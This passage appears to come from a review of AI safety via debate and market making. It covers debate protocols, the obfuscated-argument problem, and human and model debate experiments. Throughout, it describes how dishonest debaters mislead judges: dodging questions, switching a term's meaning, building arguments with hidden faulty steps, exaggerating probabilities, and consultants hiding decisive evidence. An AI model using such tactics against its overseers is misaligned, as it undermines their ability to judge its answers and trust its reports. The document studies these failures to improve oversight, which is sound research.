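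A judge in a debate only has to decide which side did better, but the judge in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments. M learns to predict the judge's belief, whether or not it is true. If a false argument convinces the judge and no argument from Adv can change the judge's mind, M will give the false answer.

A reader of *AI safety via market making* objected that the method was also less efficient than debate. Suppose the judge must sum 1,024 numbers but can add only two at a time. Debaters can split the list in half ten times, as in the prime debate, while Adv would have to take the judge through about a thousand additions. Hubinger replied that Adv could quote M's predictions for the two halves of the list, leaving the judge one addition to check. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, he uses similar arguments to show that market making with an optimal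 M can settle every problem that the basic debate game can, and probably harder ones.

The judge then has to trust M's predictions about the halves without checking them. M might wrongly predict that 2 + 5 is 8 and that 8 − 5 is 2, and Adv could cite either mistake to support the other. The judge can avoid this circular reasoning for sums by accepting only arguments that rely on shorter lists, but when the question is about the minimum wage, it is often unclear which of two questions is simpler.

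Market making also requires both models to care only about the reward for their current step. If Adv planned ahead, it could hold arguments back and release them in small pieces to earn more over time. In debate, the models may plan within a debate but should not plan across debates. Hubinger sees market making's stricter condition as an advantage, because he expects detecting whether a model plans ahead at all to be easier than working out how far ahead it plans.

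Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version. The same language model played both M and Adv. It followed written instructions, with no extra training and no human judge. M could give up to ten judgements, and the exchange ended early if the last three differed by no more than 20 percentage points. On five sets of factual and ethical questions, the accuracy of Qwen3 models rose by an average of 6 to 10 points over their first answers. GPT models gained an average of 1 to 3 points on four of the sets and lost 1 on the fifth. Two of the five GPT models became less accurate on four of the five sets.

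Some of the gain may come simply from letting M reconsider its answer several times. M also had no human belief to predict, so the experiment doesn't test whether people who have heard every argument end up believing the truth.

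## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find, and debate rules that handle them

The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues assumes that telling a lie is harder than refuting one, and leaves that assumption to be tested by experiment. Researchers at OpenAI began testing it in 2019, with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who didn't. One debater gave the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a worse answer using whatever tactics worked.

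The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same. The floating cube displaces its own weight in water, and since the air weighs almost nothing, the ice melts into that same amount of water.) The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript. They set the target this high because a small gain over a baseline wouldn't show that honesty had a clear advantage.

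### Dodging questions and shifting meanings

In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Workers hired online rushed their verdicts, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one.

Dishonest debaters avoided the weak points in their arguments in several ways. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density were uneven. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "uneven" meant, and added a new question to take over the conversation. Others split the problem in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking that way of splitting the problem did worse than one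 who got to build their own case.

The team responded with stricter rules. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then object to the other side's claims. A debater can concede an objection, which becomes part of the argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate by judging the narrow claim in the last round. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

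The 250-character limit made ambiguity a bigger problem. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the water need not spill, because the air bubble already took up room below the waterline. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater switched to whichever meaning defended the step being challenged, and the honest debater struggled to explain the switch within the limit.

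### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Barnes and her colleagues addressed this problem with cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent taken from the point when the opponent made a claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't adjust its answer. In the iceberg debate, the honest side asks a copy whether the displacement includes the air. If the answer is "only the ice", the honest side attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it is "ice and air", the honest side attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes. If several copies give different answers, the honest side shows the judge the contradiction.

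Cross-examining an earlier version of a debater is easy with a language model, since a developer can run it again with the later messages removed. Human debaters need a substitute, such as a rule that lets a debater who gets a surprising answer send the debate back to the round in which the opponent made the claim. The opponent commits to the answer, and the two continue from there. This works only if both act in good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back forever. In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle problems beyond PSPACE, the complexity class that the original game reaches.

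The team later had to change how it scored probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. The exaggerated figure is closer to the truth 98 times in 100, so debaters trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate. The new score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that exaggerating loses more in the two cases where the claim is false than it gains in the other 98.

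### One false step that neither side can find

These rules helped against evasion and ambiguity. They did not help when an argument was too complicated for either debater to see through.

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes squirts water further than the other. She was confident that without friction both jets had to reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she then used Bernoulli's principle (a fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster) to argue that one jet would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw. The judge could have compared it with the perpetual motion argument and picked the more convincing of the two. But debate is supposed to spare a judge who doesn't understand the subject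 from having to weigh two large arguments as a whole.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated if it has a faulty step that neither debater can find in reasonable time, even though both may know that its conclusion is false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

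They also give a recipe for building such an argument. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and claims both that A is true and that if A is true, then F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true, because in logic "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Bob knows one claim is false, but he doesn't know which. Alice can defend each claim in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and only one of them is false.

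In the debate about counting primes, Bob won because he could count the primes in each half and see which count was wrong. Here he has to guess at each of the ten splits, so he reaches the false claim once in 1,024 debates. In the other 1,023, the judge finds that the claim in dispute is true, and Alice wins.

The judge can't take Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Spot checks hardly help either. If an undecided judge checks 100 of the 1,024 claims at random and finds nothing wrong, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to about 53%.

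A simpler example uses a six-hundred-digit number that nobody can factor, though quick tests prove that it isn't prime. Alice claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because Bob could explain that searching for factors is far harder than checking the proof behind a primality test. They found no similar way to tell the dishonest physics arguments from the honest ones, which were also long and could also be undone by a single error.

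This evidence comes from a few problems and a small group of people. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But in the debates they had in mind, both sides are copies of the same model, so if Alice can't find a flaw, Bob probably can't either.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to check every step, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion could be false only if many of its steps were. They thought many important decisions have no argument of either kind. For example, an expert may be right to trust an intuition built over years of solving similar problems, yet be unable to break it into steps a layperson can follow. The same problem arises in amplification when a person unknowingly splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

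### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, Alice must write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob reads it and points to a step he thinks is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier ones it depends on. If the step is sound, Alice wins; otherwise, Bob wins.

This rules out the argument about factors. A person can't check "there is no factor below X" as a single step, so Alice would have to write out a division for every candidate, and there are far too many. Bob can go through whatever she does write out line by line.

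Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle, the computer science term for a source that answers questions without revealing how. Alice and Bob have learned to predict what a person would say. Only the judge has to ask a real person, and the number of questions does not grow with the length of the argument. The honest debater needs little more computation than the argument takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The name refers to this double saving, for the debaters and the judge.

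People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has been told to leave out studies with clear flaws. When she leaves one out, she states how likely a person is to call it flawed, say 75%. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. If Bob accepts the estimate, a random draw with those odds decides whether the argument continues with or without the study. Both debaters contribute to the random number, so neither controls the draw.

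Alice could still be slightly wrong at every step, and the errors could add up. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 judgements all come out "yes", and people would certainly say yes to each. If Alice gives each "yes" a probability of 99%, each estimate is off by only one percentage point, but the conclusion's probability falls from 100% to 37%. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the 100, the same errors make almost no difference.

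The protocol therefore needs a limit, called a Lipschitz condition, on how sensitive the conclusion is to changes in the judgements. If no judgement's probability changes by more than ε, the conclusion's probability must change by less than K × ε, where K is a fixed number. The number of human judgements required grows with the square of K, so a conclusion that is ten times as sensitive needs a hundred times as many.

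The constant is large, however. Even when K is 1, the protocol as written has the judge collect about 20 million human answers on the disputed step, because Alice's estimate has to be accurate to within 1/600. A tighter proof could lower this number, but measuring any opinion to within 1/600 takes hundreds of thousands of answers. In practice, a model trained to predict the raters would have to supply most of them.

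The larger drawback is that Alice must write everything out. For a big software change, she would have to explain how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Researchers originally hoped that debaters could settle a huge argument by opening up only a small part of it. Barnes and Christiano had pointed out in 2020 that if debaters can write out their whole arguments, a developer could have a model that imitates a person check every step. Doubly-efficient debate improves on this because a real person rules on the step that matters most, but it covers no larger class of arguments. It also assumes that people are not systematically wrong about the steps. Holland and colleagues showed with this protocol that a correct verdict does not determine what else a transcript conveys.

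### Putting a probability on each sub-claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting arguments up as the debate goes along, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

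A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. These imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from his first estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
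4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues with that one.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining small claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the verdict.

Suppose Alice correctly says that the cinema program works, and Bob puts this at 30%. She says that his estimate is too low and offers two sub-claims, that the program handles 50-rouble notes correctly and that it does the same for 100-rouble notes. If Bob thinks each is 90% likely, independently of the other, the program has an 81% chance of being right, and Alice gains from the 51-point difference. He could instead stay consistent with 30% by putting each at about 55%. Alice then picks the claim about 50-rouble notes and says that 55% is too low. When the judge rules that the claim is true, she gains from a 45-point difference. If Bob doubts a good argument, he therefore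 loses at some point. The stakes also rise each round, so a late gain outweighs what Alice lost earlier.

Suppose that Alice's argument is obfuscated. She offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can express this by giving the conclusion no chance of being true and each sub-claim a 90% chance. Alice then has to pick a sub-claim, and her best hope is to say that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the sub-claim is true and she gains 10 points, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 90. On average she gains nothing, so hiding a flaw so well that she can't find it herself no longer helps her.

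Unfortunately, Bob can give the same estimates when all ten sub-claims are true. Alice then knows he is wrong, but she can show an error of only 10 points on any one sub-claim. If she splits that sub-claim into ten more, he can shrink the error to one point, and to a tenth of a point if she splits again.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. A split is ρ-stable (rho-stable) if errors of at most ε in the sub-claims' probabilities change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. When ten sub-claims must all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round to make up for the shrinking errors. If the protocol is set for a ρ of 4 but the argument has a ρ of 10, the errors shrink faster than the stakes grow, and an honest Alice can lose.

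Unstable arguments make the protocol less useful, but not less safe. Bob can still beat the false ones, though he will also beat the true ones. Alice only needs to find one stable argument for her answer. To defend a piece of software, for example, she could offer many overlapping tests, so that her case still holds if one test proves less than it seemed to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof assistant such as Lean for mathematical sub-claims, where everything may depend on a single step, and debate for less exact ones.

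### What the guarantee is worth

If Bob's estimates leave Alice nothing to exploit, her only reward is a small one at the start, which depends on how well her answer agrees with his first estimate. Over many questions, this reward is roughly proportional to how often she is right. An honest Alice with stable arguments earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of levels and the last round's stake is 1. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. Training has to detect this small difference amid a lot of noise, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that getting a useful signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates.

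The guarantee holds on average over a set of questions. On any one question, Bob's estimates may be badly wrong and Alice may gain from giving a false answer. That may be acceptable in training, where rewards over many debates shape the model, but it is much less reassuring for someone who needs the answer to one important question.

The guarantee also depends on Alice committing first, because the proof constructs Bob's estimates from her strategy. In the Stackelberg equilibrium it assumes, she chooses the strategy that gives her the highest reward, given that Bob will choose his best reply to it. A developer would therefore have to let Bob adapt each time Alice changes, which is harder than training both at once and hoping that they converge. If training reaches such an equilibrium, and for nearly all questions Alice has a stable argument whose sub-claims she can answer, she will answer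 nearly all the questions correctly.

Bob starts by treating every combination of true and false sub-claims as equally likely. Whenever some pattern would let Alice tell his estimates from the truth, he corrects for it, and the proof shows that he soon runs out of patterns to correct. But nobody could carry out these corrections, because each one requires knowing the truth. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob of moderate size exists, and training would still have to find him. The bound on his size also grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims per split, and going from five to ten multiplies it by about 65,000.

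An earlier version of the paper itself contained a hard-to-find error. It defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities (how likely one sub-claim is given the others), which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found the mistake, corrected it and became co-authors. The corrected definition uses each sub-claim's overall probability instead.

### Random checks on robust arguments

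In October 2026, those three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her conclusion must follow from these answers by a rule that everyone agreed on at the start, such as a majority vote. Bob then works out how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the sub-claims, and Alice loses at once if this sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using odds that he calculates from the structure of the argument, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim.

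Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers on some question, a majority, are sound and support a claim. If there is really no majority, at most 49 papers do, so she has misreported at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random without reading any papers, and his chance of picking a misreported one is at least 17/66, or slightly more than a quarter.

If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper makes the majority false. Checking one of the 50 at random would find the error only one time in 50. Under this rule, Bob can point out that her conclusion depends on every one of the 50 papers, and Alice loses without any check. Li and colleagues consider the rule reasonable for questions that depend on imprecise human judgement, since people should be suspicious of a conclusion that a single mistake could overturn.

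The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of query complexity. Bob considers every set of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if Alice had misreported exactly those. He gives each sub-claim a weight so that every such set has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the total weight of all sub-claims as low as possible. That lowest total is ρ, the same quantity that measures stability in prover-estimator debate. Bob picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she misreported form one of these sets, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 of 99 papers, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 3.9.

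If Bob picks a misreported sub-claim, Alice has to defend something false at the next level, and he gets another chance of the same kind. The table shows the results for three levels, assuming each sub-claim also rests on 99 smaller ones.

| What Alice reports | Misreports needed to hide a false conclusion | Chance of hitting one with a single pick | Chance of catching her after three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
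| 66 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 17 | more than 1 in 4 | at least 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 hold, and all are needed | 1 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

Each run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. An honest Alice never loses, so the debaters can repeat the process to improve the odds, and about 190 runs raise them to 95%. The judge looks at no more than 190 of the 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom of the tree.

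This calculation assumes the judge never makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 190 runs about 85% of the time, so a single loss would no longer prove her wrong. Asking several people about each final claim would help only with mistakes they don't share.

The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. It holds in the worst case, meaning for each individual question and not only on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each side's best choice whatever the other side does. Bob's odds depend only on the structure of the argument, so he doesn't have to adapt to Alice over long training. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they have not tried it. All three repairs are mathematical results, and none of the papers tests its protocol on people or language models.

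### Why better rules alone won't go further

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, only asking people questions and seeing their answers. When there are d levels, every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the claims at the bottom are all different, finding a flaw reliably takes on the order of ρ^d questions. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, needs at least 52 questions.

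The reason is that however the checker spreads its questions over the bottom-level claims, it will rarely ask about some set of claims that could overturn the conclusion. If the answers to those claims changed, the conclusion would become false, but the checker would usually see exactly what it saw before. This is true even if the checker can see the entire tree and Bob is honest.

The count includes both Bob's predictions of what people would say and the questions the judge puts to real people, so doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict the result. It can settle the same tree with one real human judgement, but only after Bob has worked through nearly a million bottom-level claims to decide which one to dispute.

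To do better, a protocol would need more than people's answers. Researchers in other areas of complexity theory have found much more powerful protocols by using the code of the program that does the judging. Nobody can read the code of a person's judgement, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods would carry over. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about how people judge might help, or whether Bob could use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice. He doesn't use that ability in their protocol, so a simple program that understood the structure of the argument could replace him.

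These results make precise what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020, that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is robust. They help most when many separate pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, as in a large body of research, and much less with the physics problems. An argument with 1,024 steps that must all be true can be split in half ten times. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but over ten splits these multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so catching one false step takes about as many checks as the argument has steps.

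## Debates judged by people

In debate protocols with mathematical guarantees, the judge has to settle only one small claim. In the main experiments with people since 2022, the judge has instead read a whole exchange and decided which side is right.

The first results were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two experiments, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. People wrote the arguments, and the questions came from the QuALITY dataset. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these short debates, which limited access to the text, with later ones in which the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge.

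### A story the judge can't read

In that later design, the hidden-passage test, both debaters read a short story, while the judge sees only a question about it and two possible answers. One debater defends the right answer and the other the wrong one. They can quote only short pieces of the story.

Suppose the question is why a pilot turned his ship around. One debater says the pilot was afraid. The other says he was short of fuel, and quotes a line where he complains about the fuel gauge. The first debater then quotes a later line where the pilot admits the gauge was fine. The judge has never seen the story but can now make a good guess.

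Hiding the story from the judge stands in for a gap in expertise. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024), a talk by the researcher who led the first of these experiments, explains that real sandwiching tests, which involve non-experts, a model and experts, are hard to set up repeatedly. Withholding a story creates a capability gap between people of equal ability. Because the story is fiction, the judge can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge, and someone who reads the whole story can establish the correct answer.

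### Debaters from a university debating team

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used 19 people as both debaters and judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debating team, and six belonged to the research team. They debated reading-comprehension questions that most readers had answered wrongly when given 45 seconds with the story, but that every reader had answered correctly with unlimited time.

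In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software highlighted as genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. In the consultancy baseline, a single person had twice the space and defended the wrong answer half the time. The team also ran both protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters.

| Who argued | Protocol | Sessions | Judge's accuracy |
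|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

Human debate beat human consultancy by ten points, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The comparison was not tightly controlled, because the team added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

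With GPT-4 there was no significant difference, partly because it was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated an earlier quotation. It was also bad at deceiving judges. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time if it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

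Michael and his co-authors read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 for each protocol. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the decisive evidence from the consultant. A consultant who says the pilot was short of fuel has no reason to mention the later line about the gauge, and the judge doesn't know to ask for it.

Debates failed for different reasons, and one debate could fail for several. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument. In 33%, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could answer the argument that had just persuaded the judge.

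Michael and colleagues regard most of these faults as fixable. For instance, a rule could make judges wait one more round after changing their minds, and more skilled debaters would miss less evidence. But the researchers acknowledge that more skilled debaters would also lie better, and that the dishonest side may have lost some debates only because nobody thought of the winning trick.

The judges' confidence matched their accuracy more closely after human debates than after human consultancies, with an average gap of 11 percentage points rather than 17. Even after debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

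Overconfidence lowered the judges' scores. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who answered "50%" at the start and stopped would score −1. The average score was −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored higher on average by answering "50%" and stopping at the start.

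### More persuasive models as debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the gain from AI debaters that GPT-4 had failed to produce a year earlier. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. They wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another copy that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Each debate had three rounds. Debaters could use up to 150 words per argument, and consultants up to 300.

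The human judges were 21 paid workers, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in the final test. Models also acted as judges.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Best model judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The accuracy figure for people without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both used the same questions. Judges who only read a finished transcript were as accurate as those who could question the debaters. This is surprising, since questions let judges direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

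The team then tested whether better debaters make the judge more or less accurate. They built 20 debaters of varying strength from four models, ranked them by how often they persuaded a model judge, and had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive. Selecting for persuasiveness improved the arguments for the right answer more than the arguments for the wrong one.

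With consultants, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. This may be partly because the judge was gullible. Michael points out that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. But he adds that the result for debate held in a follow-up with trained debaters and a calibrated judge.

There is less evidence from human judges. Khan's team had people judge debates by two weaker models, collecting 519 verdicts on debates and consultancies. The judges were less accurate in these debates than in debates by GPT-4-Turbo. This fits the pattern, but a weaker model may be worse at finding the right passage in a story as well as less persuasive.

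These results are the most direct support so far for the claim by Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the models' training had inclined them towards honesty, and Khan and colleagues don't claim that a model that tends to deceive would behave the same way.

Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in the previous experiment. People who judged debates were slightly underconfident. After debates that judges could only read, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge.

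### Why verified quotations matter

In both hidden-passage experiments, the judge had one kind of evidence that didn't depend on trusting either debater. In Khan's version, a program compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched exactly. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

Without such a check, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a scene in which the pilot runs out of fuel. The honest debater could object that the scene doesn't exist, but the liar could say the same about the honest debater's quotations, and the judge would have no way to choose between them. Khan and colleagues state that their results hold only where debaters can show the judge some form of verified evidence.

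With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was lowest when debaters could argue but not quote, highest when they could quote but not argue, and in between when they could do both. Adding the debaters' own arguments to the quotations therefore helped the liar on balance. Human judges seem to have used the transcripts in a similar way, since 81% of those who answered a survey said they relied mainly on the quotations.

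A verified quotation shows only that the words are in the story. It may still mislead, and some facts are hard to quote. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen quotations badly, and in 26% the right answer was hard to show by quotation. Ought had the same difficulty with its film reviews, where no short quotation established the activists' age.

### Finding evidence or checking arguments

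One objection to the hidden-passage test is that the debaters may have helped the judges only by supplying missing evidence, without making them better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Kenton and colleagues raise a similar objection, that withholding the text limits the judge artificially, so the test can't fully examine the advantages that theory predicts for debate. A person judging a far more capable model may have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

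One reply is that consultants supply evidence too. Michael's human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and his debaters only 3.5%, yet judges were more accurate after the debates. So the amount of evidence can't explain the gain.

A consultant who defends the wrong answer can mislead the judge by hiding the passage that matters, while an opponent in a debate looks for it. This explains the most common error in consultancy, which Khan's team found in 74% of the failed sessions. It also fits the finding that quotations without arguments worked best.

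The objection is therefore largely right about where the gain comes from, but the gain is still useful. Someone reading the forty-page argument about the minimum wage would benefit from an opponent who produces the three studies it left out. It is less clear whether an opponent helps when both sides accept the evidence but disagree about what follows from it, and tests in which the judge sees all the material have given much weaker results.

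The judges in these experiments also had to weigh a whole transcript, without the rules that Irving, Barnes and their colleagues designed to narrow a dispute to one point. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this looser form of debate.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges will already have beliefs about many questions that matter, and a debater could win by telling them what they want to hear. This is less of a risk when the question is about a pilot in an unfamiliar science-fiction story, because judges have no strong feelings about the answer.

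Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Their judges were 34 people who accepted the mainstream science on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether each claim was true or false, and scientific papers supplied the ground truth. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and could cite sources, and the judge could question them after each round. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancies.

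| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate. After debate, mainstream judges were therefore 15.2 points more accurate than after consultancy, while the difference among sceptics was smaller and not statistically significant. The abstract reports the 15.2 points as an improvement for mainstream judges, which makes debate look more useful to them than to sceptics.

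When the consultant disagreed with a judge's first answer, the judge switched in about 60% of sessions. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when the consultant argued against it. They abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of all consultancies, compared with 8.6% of all debates, where an opponent was there to object.

The experiment is a milder test of prejudice than it appears, because the two groups started with almost the same accuracy. A person's general view of the pandemic evidently had little influence on whether they got these claims right. The mask claim shows why, since someone who strongly favours masks might reject it and someone who distrusts them might accept it.

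Judges were overconfident after both protocols, but less so after debates, where their Brier score was 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50%" scores 0.25, so even after debates the judges' stated confidence was only slightly more useful than no opinion. The scale may explain some of this, because it ran from 0 to 100 even though a judge choosing between two answers can't sensibly be less than 50% sure of the one they picked.

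A later version of the study added climate claims. Rahman and colleagues report that, across the two subjects, human judges were 4 to 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

### Claude Opus 4.5 debates new technology

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues had more participants, 507, and each judged only one case. It covered ten scientific and technological developments that many people haven't heard of or don't believe in. Participants first gave their view on the general topic, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements. In the supersonic case, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The other was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

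Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model than the earlier debaters, argued for three rounds of up to 100 words each. The participants read the debate and chose again. Other participants questioned a single consultant instead.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
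| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.25%) | 39 (48.75%) | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The rise after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). Consultancy changed slightly more answers for the worse (18) than for the better (16). This near balance would be expected if people tended to follow a consultant who was wrong half the time.

An accuracy of 57.6% is still a weak basis for trusting the participants' verdicts. Random guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 people the margin of error is about ten points either way. The debate group also started well below 50%, because the false statements matched misconceptions many participants already held. Accuracy would have risen even if those participants had only doubted their first answers and guessed again.

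The last two columns of the table show that the arguments moved people towards the truth rather than just making them guess again. People who guess again give up right answers as readily as wrong ones. After the debates, the judges corrected about a third of their wrong answers and abandoned only about a tenth of their right ones.

The low final figure is a harder problem, because errors were more common among participants who began with the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after the debate, so they were still wrong more often than right, while participants who began with the true belief were right 70.2% of the time. If judges like these supplied the reward in training, a model would be rewarded more for defending the popular mistake than for correcting it.

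The debate about supersonic flight suggests why people found judging hard. One side said that Concorde, the British-French airliner, entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Anyone who has heard of Concorde can settle this at once. Anyone who hasn't is left with two confident claims and no way to check them, because the debates contained no verified quotations and the rules forbade looking anything up. Khan's team had expected debate to work poorly under these conditions.

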